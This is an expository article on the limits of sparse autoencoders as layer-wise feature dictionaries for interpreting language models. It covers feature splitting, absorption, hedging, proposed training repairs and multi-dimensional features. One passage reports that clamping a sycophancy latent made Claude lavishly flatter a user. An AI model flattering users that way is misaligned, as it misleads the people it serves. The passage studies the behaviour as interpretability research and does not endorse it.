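# Limits of layer-wise feature dictionaries: feature splitting, multi-dimensional features and cross-layer superposition

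## How a layer-wise feature dictionary works and what it assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network represents internally and how it computes its output. Since 2023 much of the field has relied on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train an SAE to take the vector of activations that one layer produces on a given input and rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each direction matches a feature, a property that the network itself represents or uses. Because a direction may not match a feature, the units of the dictionary are called latents instead. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is a fixed vector, and an activation, which is a number that depends on the input.

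Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then an MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately. Researchers can train a dictionary on the residual stream at a chosen depth or on the neurons of one MLP.

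A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation, is usually a poor unit to study because it often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. A space of 500 dimensions can hold at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading along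 one of them also picks up the features it overlaps with, which is called interference.

Superposition is useful when features are sparse, that is, zero on most inputs. Suppose two features share one dimension, one stored as positive values and the other as negative. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative numbers to zero (a ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues note that every purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained. They also warn that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because neurons would also respond to several features if a network stored its features along perpendicular directions that did not line up with the neurons.

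Bricken's team at Anthropic, an AI company, first tried to train networks without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons stayed polysemantic. The team explains this with an example in which a network has one on-off neuron and its data contain four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The team concluded that it was better to leave the network unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

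### The equations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a sparse sum of unknown true directions, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{g}_j$, where most of the $a_j$ are zero. Their goal is a dictionary that contains, for every true direction $\mathbf{g}_j$, a latent with nearly the same direction.

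An SAE goes about this in two steps. The encoder computes one number for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned bias. The list of all the $f_i$ is the code, and most of its entries should be zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's activation by its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds everything up, together with a constant vector:

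$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small over millions or billions of activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

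The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. The researcher also chooses the dictionary width, which is the number of latents. It is normally several times the number of dimensions, and sometimes hundreds of times.

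This loss does not depend on what the network later does with $\mathbf{x}$. Bricken and colleagues count that as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the network's output then serves as an independent check on it. They also preferred a simple encoder to stronger algorithms for the same problem. Finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general, and a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot read, whereas a ReLU encoder has roughly the power of one MLP layer.

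Three rules for enforcing sparsity are in common use:

- An L1 dictionary uses the penalty above, which adds a cost in proportion to the total activation and so drives weakly active latents to zero.
- A TopK dictionary has no such penalty; it keeps the K largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU dictionary learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and passes larger values through unchanged.

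The L1 rule makes the dictionary underestimate the activations of latents that remain active, because a smaller activation always incurs a smaller penalty (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). TopK avoids this and lets the researcher directly set L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

### An example in two dimensions

Let the activation have two coordinates and the dictionary three latents, with directions

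$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \quad \mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.6,\ -0.8)$$

Each has length 1. For simplicity, all biases are zero and the encoder weights are the same three vectors (Cunningham and colleagues also tie the two sets of weights). If the network has three features along these directions, and an input contains only feature 2, with value 5, then the activation is $\mathbf{x} = 5\,\mathbf{d}_2 = (-3,\ 4)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with each direction and gets −3, 5 and −1.4. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves the code (0, 5, 0). The decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4), which matches the activation exactly even though the network has three features in only two dimensions.

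The L1 penalty also shrinks the active latent in this example. The latent's best value minimises $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent's value is 4.5 when the feature's true value is 5.

Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both present with value 5. The activation is (5, 0) + (−3, 4) = (2, 4). The dot products are 2, 2 and −4.4, so the code is (2, 2, 0) and the rebuilt vector is (0.8, 1.6), well short of (2, 4). Interference from the other feature lowers each reading from 5 to 2. An encoder with its own weights can reduce such errors, but three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so the scheme works best when features rarely occur together.

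### Five assumptions

An SAE will produce latents for almost any set of vectors. To treat those latents as the network's own features, a researcher has to assume several things about the network.

A layer-wise feature dictionary requires features to be linear, because its decoder can only compute weighted sums of feature vectors. Chris Olah of Anthropic explained in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that linearity means that the vectors of features present together add, and that a feature's vector grows longer as the feature becomes more intense, without changing its meaning.

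The dictionary also assumes that features are one-dimensional, so that a single direction and a single number describe each one completely. Olah admits that Anthropic's earlier definition conflated this assumption with linearity, the claim that features add and scale, and he thinks linearity is much more fundamental. He writes that "it's back to the drawing board" if features aren't linear, but he thinks most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions.

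The method also assumes that features are sparse. Recovering a long list of feature values from a short vector is impossible in general, and becomes possible only because nearly all the values are zero. Bricken and colleagues support this assumption with a long-standing hypothesis that the underlying causes of natural data are sparse, and with the few features that researchers already knew of. They concede that researchers have only a limited understanding of which features language models contain.

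A layer-wise dictionary receives activations from only one layer, so it assumes that each feature is contained in a single layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly for this reason. At any depth, the residual stream holds the sum of what all earlier layers have written to it, so a dictionary trained there can capture a feature that several earlier layers built together, but not what later layers add to that feature.

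Last, features must be uniquely recoverable, meaning that there must be one correct list of directions and training to a low loss must find it. Cunningham and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which a dictionary with an L1 penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. But the example above shows how recovery can fail. The vector (2, 4) equals $5\mathbf{d}_1 + 5\mathbf{d}_2$, with an L1 penalty of 10. It also equals about 4.47 times a single unit vector in the same direction, with a penalty of about 4.47. If the two features often occur together, a dictionary with a spare latent can lower its loss by giving the pair its own latent, even though the network has no such feature.

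The three problems conflict with different assumptions of the method. In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent in a narrow dictionary. This counts against unique recovery, because a wider dictionary should add missing features and leave the rest unchanged. Feature absorption, a closely related problem, also counts against unique recovery. It occurs when a general latent doesn't activate on inputs where a more specific one has taken over its role. Multi-dimensional features, whose values fill a subspace of two or more dimensions or a curved surface within it, break the assumption that each feature has one dimension. Cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly represent a feature and no single layer holds all of it, breaks the assumption that each feature lies in one layer. None of the three problems bears directly on sparsity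 or on linearity in Olah's sense.

### How the method spread

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics of feature dictionaries to work on sparse coding and dictionary learning from the 1990s. Evidence that it worked on language models came in 2023.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their best-documented latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is high. Removing the latent's contribution made the network worse at predicting Arabic tokens, which suggests that the latent reflects the network's behaviour as well as the data. A second network, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose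 activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. No single neuron matched the latent. They chose this example because it was easy to check, and they took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

Cunningham and colleagues, working independently, trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They asked a language model to describe each latent in words and then predict, from the description alone, when the latent would be active. By this measure, their latents were far more interpretable than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. This advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the last layer. By swapping latent activations between sentences that differed in one name, they could also shift the Pythia model's answer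 towards the other sentence's answer with fewer changes than the older methods needed.

Both papers already showed signs of a problem, with single patterns divided among several latents. The Arabic latent missed some instances of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent for apostrophes that did not activate on many apostrophes, and others that activated on the contractions it missed. Researchers did not yet know whether these divisions existed in the network or were introduced by the dictionary.

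In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues showed that the method could scale to a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Many latents were abstract and worked across languages and on images, even though the dictionaries had been trained only on text. The latents also gave the researchers some control over the model. When they fixed a latent for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum, Claude praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" as an unmatched genius. Templeton and colleagues also note that training a dictionary once gives a researcher millions of candidate features, without the need to guess in advance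 what to look for. According to Shu and colleagues, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 at about the same time, and Google DeepMind later applied it to Gemma 2.

About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were dead, meaning inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones. Claude could name every London borough, but latents were found for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it came up in text. A concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with an estimated one billion live latents.

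Widening the dictionary had two effects. It added latents for new concepts, such as a group for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. It also split existing latents. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. New latents are what the method is meant to produce, but splitting makes it unclear which of the three dictionaries, if any, matches the network's own set of features.

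Two months later, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem in the field, followed by the difficulty of scaling up and, a long way behind, superposition in attention heads. Dictionaries had since brought so much progress on superposition that he turned to the problems after it, and he listed five that remained before networks could be understood mechanistically. He was fairly hopeful about these because researchers could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had held up almost all the work that depended on solving it. In a companion note, he discussed the features that dictionaries still missed. Claude can answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners in San Francisco, but the largest dictionary had latents for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. Olah inferred that there were at least a hundred times more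 features than anyone had extracted, most of them so rare that they might never be found. He called these missing features the dark matter of neural networks.

Researchers have since taken four approaches. Some still think that features are single directions and that the way dictionaries are trained needs fixing. Others think that many features need several dimensions, which requires a different kind of unit. A third group thinks that features span layers, and trains dictionaries that span layers too. The most radical proposal is to decompose the network's computation instead of its activations.

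## The view that features are single directions and the training needs repair

The most conservative response to feature splitting keeps single directions as the units and changes how dictionaries learn them. Researchers who take this view attribute some splitting to finer resolution, because a wider dictionary has room for distinctions that a narrower one must ignore. They consider the rest an error caused by the sparsity penalty, because when one feature always comes with another, the true code doesn't have the lowest penalty.

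### Splitting as finer resolution

The standard example, from Bricken and colleagues, is base64, a format that encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-latent dictionary had a single latent for base64 text. Their 4,096-latent dictionary had three in its place: one active mainly on digits within base64, one mainly on letters, and one on strings that encode ASCII text (ordinary characters). Few people would have thought to look for an ASCII latent, but the distinction helps a language model predict the string. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, so the first character in each group of four must be a capital letter or one of the letters a to f.

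Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give a plainer case. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they found two latents for tokens that start with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. To detect such splits, they train a classifier on one latent, then on two, and so on, and track its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with false alarms and missed cases. Going from one latent to two raised the F1 for L by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They don't regard this kind of split as a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and a researcher may want either two separate latents or a single one for the letter.

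In the wider dictionary, however, a general latent such as "base64" often disappears, or fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Finer resolution can't fully explain this, because it would leave "base64" active alongside "digit in base64".

### How the sparsity penalty causes absorption

Chanin and colleagues trace the gaps to the loss function. Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 be "the word *short*". Feature 2 is never present without feature 1. Their true directions $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$ are perpendicular and of length 1, and each feature has value 1 when present. Now take a family of dictionaries with a dial $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

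$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{g}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{g}_2, \quad \mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{g}_2, \quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{g}_1, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{g}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{g}_1$$

As before, the $\mathbf{w}$ vectors belong to the encoder and the $\mathbf{d}$ vectors to the decoder, and all biases are zero. At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches its feature. At $\delta = 1$ the "short" latent also writes the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" latent stays silent on "short". Three kinds of input can occur:

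| Features present | Probability | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | $p_{10}$ | $1$ | $0$ | $\mathbf{g}_1$ |
| Both | $p_{11}$ | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2 + \delta\mathbf{g}_1 = \mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2$ |
| Neither | $p_{00}$ | $0$ | $0$ | $\mathbf{0}$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error can't distinguish these dictionaries. The average L1 penalty can:

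$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With $p_{10} = 0.2$ and $p_{11} = 0.1$, it drops from 0.4 without absorption to 0.3 with full absorption.

Absorption lengthens the absorbing latent's decoder vector, and the loss that Templeton and colleagues used penalizes length. When activations are weighted by that length, the penalty becomes $p_{10} + p_{11}(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2})$. The square root grows more slowly than $\delta$, so the penalty still falls as $\delta$ increases, from 0.4 to about 0.341. Length weighting therefore weakens the incentive to absorb but does not remove it. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding inequality for latents of fixed length and arbitrary activations. They add that a TopK dictionary has the same incentive without any penalty term. Absorption lets it reconstruct "short" with one active latent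 instead of two, which frees one of the K places for another latent.

The proof covers only one family of dictionaries, so Chanin and colleagues also trained small ones. They built 50-dimensional data from four features. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent dictionary recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the dictionary learned the absorbed solution for that pair and recovered the other two features.

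Absorption also occurred under less tidy conditions. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent was weakly active when the specific feature was also present, and inactive once the general feature was weak enough. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

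### The first-letter experiment

Spelling is a good test of absorption in a real model because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and took the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction of the activation. They compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. No dictionary had first-letter latents that matched the probes.

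One dictionary at layer 3 has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for variants of "short" activates instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually does on the words it detects, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

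To test whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in the correct letter's score relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, whereas no other latent had an effect near 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The latent's effect on the answer therefore came from its small component along "starts with S". A researcher who had inspected only the main latent's strongest examples would have seen no sign of the gap.

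They used this case to define an absorption rate. It is the share of correctly probed words for which every main latent for the letter is inactive while another latent, pointing at least slightly along the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. They found absorption in hundreds of dictionaries, including L1 and TopK dictionaries they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The rate probably understates the problem, since it excludes cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent remains weakly active. The measure also stops working from about layer 18 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to the position where it will give its answer.

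Adjusting the sparsity didn't give clean latents. At low L0, first-letter latents were rarely wrong but missed many words, and at high L0 they caught most words but also many wrong ones. The best L0 also differed from letter to letter.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but narrow dictionaries have the opposite fault, called hedging, in which a latent for one feature also captures part of a related feature that has no latent of its own.

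Suppose a dictionary for the same two features has room for only one latent. If that latent points exactly along $\mathbf{g}_1$, it misses feature 2 on a tenth of all inputs, and the average squared error is 0.1. The best single direction is a mixture, about $0.92\,\mathbf{g}_1 + 0.38\,\mathbf{g}_2$, which cuts the average error to about 0.059 but makes the latent slightly wrong on every input where it is active. Hedging puts part of the specific feature into the general latent because doing so reduces reconstruction error, so removing the sparsity penalty wouldn't help. Absorption, by contrast, is caused by the sparsity rule and puts part of the general feature into the specific latent.

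Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report what looks like hedging in a real dictionary with 512 latents. Its latent for words beginning with "a" also contains small amounts of the directions for "as-", "ab-", "ap-" and "ah-". They identified those directions from a dictionary 256 times as wide, so the evidence depends on the wider dictionary being right.

Under standard training, widening a dictionary to reduce hedging also creates more opportunity for absorption, so no width clearly avoids both.

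### Repairs to the training objective

One proposal replaces the count of active latents with description length, the number of bits needed to write down both the activations and the dictionary. This penalizes wider dictionaries, because naming one latent out of 512 takes 9 bits and naming one out of 4,096 takes 12. Splitting the base64 latent is therefore worthwhile only if the finer latents save more bits than they add. Whether description length also prevents absorption depends on how the bits are counted. In the two-feature example, if each latent's on-off state is encoded separately, the true dictionary takes about 1.35 bits per input and the absorbed one about 1.19, so absorption still gives the shorter description. If the code uses the fact that feature 2 implies feature 1, both take about 1.16 bits and the incentive for absorption disappears. Removing the incentive therefore requires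 a training target that accounts for the hierarchy, which the other repairs build in more directly.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ latents must rebuild the activation by themselves, the first $m_2$ must do so as well, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors:

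$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\|^2$$

The loss also includes a small term that keeps latents from dying. General latents tend to end up in the inner dictionaries because they reduce the error most when few latents are available.

The two-feature example shows why this discourages absorption when the general latent is in the inner dictionary and the specific one is outside it. On an input with both features, the inner dictionary rebuilds only $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g}_1$, with a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption therefore adds $\delta^2$ to the error, whereas it added no error without nesting. With the L1 penalty at weight $\lambda$, the total loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, compared with $\delta = 1$ without nesting. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the specific latent absorbs 5% of the general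 feature instead of all of it.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a tree of features. The standard dictionary's general latents stopped activating whenever their more specific features appeared, while the nested dictionary's kept activating. The same problem arose in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. At 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, nested dictionaries had much lower absorption than standard ones at the same L0 and were better at erasing a chosen concept from the model, but they reconstructed the activations slightly less well. Bussmann and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile, and it probably is for anyone who wants latents that work as classifiers.

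But inner dictionaries are narrow, so the argument about hedging applies to them too. Tilting the general latent even slightly towards the specific feature lowers the inner error and barely harms the full dictionary, so some hedging should remain. The nested dictionary in the synthetic test did have small overlaps between latents and features they weren't supposed to represent, which is at least consistent with this.

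Jin and colleagues argue that the problem comes from measuring sparsity one input at a time. Their method, C²R, treats a latent's activations across a batch of inputs as one vector and penalises that vector's length. For example, a batch of ten inputs might contain two with only feature 1, one with both features and seven with neither. The L1 penalty, weighted by decoder length, is 4 for the true dictionary and about 3.41 for the absorbed one. The batch penalty is $\sqrt{3} + 1$, or about 2.73, for the true dictionary and $\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, for the absorbed one, so the true dictionary now has the lower penalty. Applying such a penalty to every pair of latents would also merge unrelated features, so C²R compares each latent only with the one whose decoder direction is closest and weights the penalty by the square of their similarity.

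The guarantee has a condition because, before this weighting is applied, the batch penalty falls slightly as absorption begins and rises only after a threshold. The threshold is lower when the general feature often occurs without the specific one. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 absorbing pairs in their own dictionaries and found that 88.1% met the condition. For a typical pair, the threshold is about a tenth of full absorption. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction quality, which would be an advantage over nested dictionaries.

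*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent has a parent and can be active only when its parent is. Each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, must reconstruct the activation, much as in a nested dictionary. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to parents that are often active or leave large errors. At an L0 of 80, a four-level tree matched or beat both TopK and nested dictionaries on reconstruction and on measures of hierarchy.

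Their study also exposes a weakness in how earlier work identified hierarchies. The usual test counts one latent as the parent of another if the first is active whenever the second is. Cao and colleagues found that a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", passed this test as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on all the political words. So they also require both decoder vectors to point along the direction that a probe finds for the specific concept. Evidently, two latents can be active together without forming a real hierarchy, and a method could lower its measured absorption by keeping general latents weakly active.

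All these repairs are hard to evaluate. The main absorption test uses first letters, because the correct answer is known for every word and the task is easy to prompt. Nobody has a comparable list of the inputs on which a latent for deception should be active. Repairs that do well on spelling may also do well on other features, but the spelling results alone can't show that.

### A theory in which lost latents return

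Peng and colleagues make the boldest case for single directions, arguing that standard dictionaries already recover the right units if they are wide enough and allow enough active latents. They assume that a network has $M$ true features, which they call atoms, that at most $K$ are present on any input, and that no combination of up to $2K$ atomic directions comes close to cancelling out. Under these assumptions, an activation determines which atoms produced it.

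From this they prove that, if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can describe every activation exactly. A smaller dictionary can do so only if it uses at least twice as many latents on some inputs.

Real dictionaries are far smaller than $M$ and only approximate. A further theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents and the right sparsity recovers atom $i$ whenever

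$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms come within reach, while the common ones stay. The guarantee is weak in practice. If the probability of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the width, or about 362 atoms for 131,072 latents before the constant is taken into account. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more than the theorem promises.

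The theory makes three predictions that go against the usual view that latents are unstable and become ever finer as dictionaries grow. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents for whatever is common to both datasets. A wide enough dictionary should contain both general and specific latents, so a general latent lost to splitting should eventually reappear in wider dictionaries.

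Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. Counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, they found that about 70% of the latents at width 4,096 had a match in each of the five wider dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding the directions of greatest variance, the shared portion was mostly about 1% and never more than 15%. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at each level was best in one of the two widest dictionaries.

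The general latent for "a" words disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew, as predicted. At width 512, it activated on at least 87% of the words in each of the groups "ah-", "ab-", "ap-" and "as-". At width 2,048, it still activated on all the "ah-" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups, each of which now had its own latent with some of the "a" direction mixed in. At width 131,072, a general latent again activated on at least 93% of every group, alongside specific latents that no longer contained the "a" direction.

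Those dictionaries differed in sparsity as well as width, because Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents at the smaller widths and 128 at the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip and recovery disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly come from allowing too few active latents. This supports the view that training is at fault, but it makes the return of the "a" latent weaker evidence for the effect of width. But the comparison at equal sparsity left out several intermediate widths, including 2,048, where the "a" latent had its gaps, so it could have missed a dip there.

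Allowing more active latents removed splitting but usually made the remaining latents less stable. In five of six comparisons, raising the number to 128 reduced the share of a smaller dictionary's latents that reappeared in all the larger ones. For the Gemini model at width 4,096, the share fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. Peng and colleagues take this as support for the common practice of raising K along with width, but it leaves researchers without a single setting that gives both stable latents and intact general ones. Even two dictionaries of width 32,768 that differed only in their random start had matches for just 54.5% of their latents.

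The theory also has to explain why Chanin and colleagues found absorption so widely. Part of the answer may be that their dictionaries also allowed too few active latents. In their synthetic test of a TopK-style dictionary, each input contained 2.14 features on average, but the dictionary could use an average of only 2 latents. Absorption reduced the average number of latents needed to 1.90, just under the limit. This closely fits Peng and colleagues' diagnosis. Chanin and colleagues still doubt that tuning width or sparsity is enough, because a higher L0 came with other errors across the Gemma dictionaries.

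A deeper disagreement is about how strongly features are present. Full absorption subtracts the specific feature's value from the general latent's activation. This adds no reconstruction error when the two values are always equal, as in Chanin and colleagues' proof. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific feature can be stronger. The subtraction would then give a negative number, which a latent can't represent, so the absorbed dictionary no longer reconstructs every input exactly. The amount of absorption to expect from an otherwise well-trained dictionary therefore depends on how the strengths of general and specific features vary together in real networks, which neither study measured.

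Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their predictions on the residual stream of a model that generates text, where most of the evidence for splitting and absorption comes from. They used the latents of their widest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they analysed how smaller dictionaries had mixed the atoms. If a still wider dictionary split those latents again, the "a" latent that came back at width 131,072 might not be final either.

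## The view that many features need several dimensions

A latent that activates only on "Tuesday" can be accurate but capture only part of a feature. If the network represents the days of the week as positions on a circle, the feature is the whole circle and "Tuesday" is one point on it. Researchers who take this view think that many latents are fragments of multi-dimensional features. Changing the sparsity rule wouldn't help much, because each latent in the dictionary is a single direction and a circle needs two dimensions.

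### Linear features with several dimensions

This view still assumes linearity. Olah has two conditions for linearity, which he calls composition as addition and intensity as scaling. In his July 2024 note for Anthropic, he worked out what they require of a feature with several dimensions.

A multi-dimensional feature can meet the addition condition by occupying a subspace perpendicular, or nearly perpendicular, to those of other features. For example, changing the represented day from Tuesday to Wednesday then barely affects a reading of the represented temperature.

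Representing intensity by scaling puts tighter limits on the shape of the feature manifold, which is the curve or surface that the feature's values trace. Each ray from zero must have a fixed meaning, so a change of meaning requires a change of direction, and the whole manifold shrinks to zero as the intensity falls. On a circle of days, a faint Tuesday is a shorter vector in the same direction as a strong Tuesday, and Wednesday points in a different direction. A straight line of temperatures starting at zero would break this rule, because the vectors for 20 degrees and 40 degrees would differ only in length.

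Much of the evidence for single directions is consistent with this view, because a probe or a steering vector deals with one property that a researcher chose in advance, and that property still has its own ray. But a circle contains infinitely many rays and none of them is special, so the rays a dictionary includes depend on how many latents it has. On this account, feature splitting is unsurprising, since a wider dictionary divides the same circle into smaller pieces.

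Olah doesn't claim that the distinction is always sharp. He thinks one can probably describe any multi-dimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional features that form a basis for it. A single feature would be the more natural description if the representation were continuous, for example if the network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models represent days and months in circles, but whether each circle is one feature or several is disputed.

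### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turn the idea into a model of activations that they call an additive mixture of manifolds. The network has many manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \mathcal{M}_2, \dots$, each inside a subspace of few dimensions. An activation is a sum of one point from each of the few manifolds present on that input:

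$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{m}_i, \qquad \mathbf{m}_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of features that are present. If every manifold is a ray, each point $\mathbf{m}_i$ is a number times a fixed direction, and the formula becomes the sum of scaled directions that an SAE assumes. Multi-dimensional features can also be in superposition. For example, 300 circles need 600 dimensions to keep their planes from overlapping, so some of the planes must overlap in a 500-dimensional activation.

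The model keeps Olah's addition condition but not his scaling condition. For example, it allows a feature to be a disk on which the distance from the centre is part of the meaning. Under the scaling condition, that distance could only be the feature's strength. Bhalla and colleagues use the model because it is precise enough to prove things about and to build test data from, but they don't claim that real networks fit it.

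### Rebuilding a circle from single directions

A circle shows what a dictionary of directions has to do with such a feature. Take a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, and $n$ latents that point in evenly spaced directions around it. Suppose that only the nearest latent is active, as in a TopK dictionary with K = 1. The worst points lie halfway between two latents, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each, and there the best multiple of the nearest direction misses by

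$$\sin(\pi/n)$$

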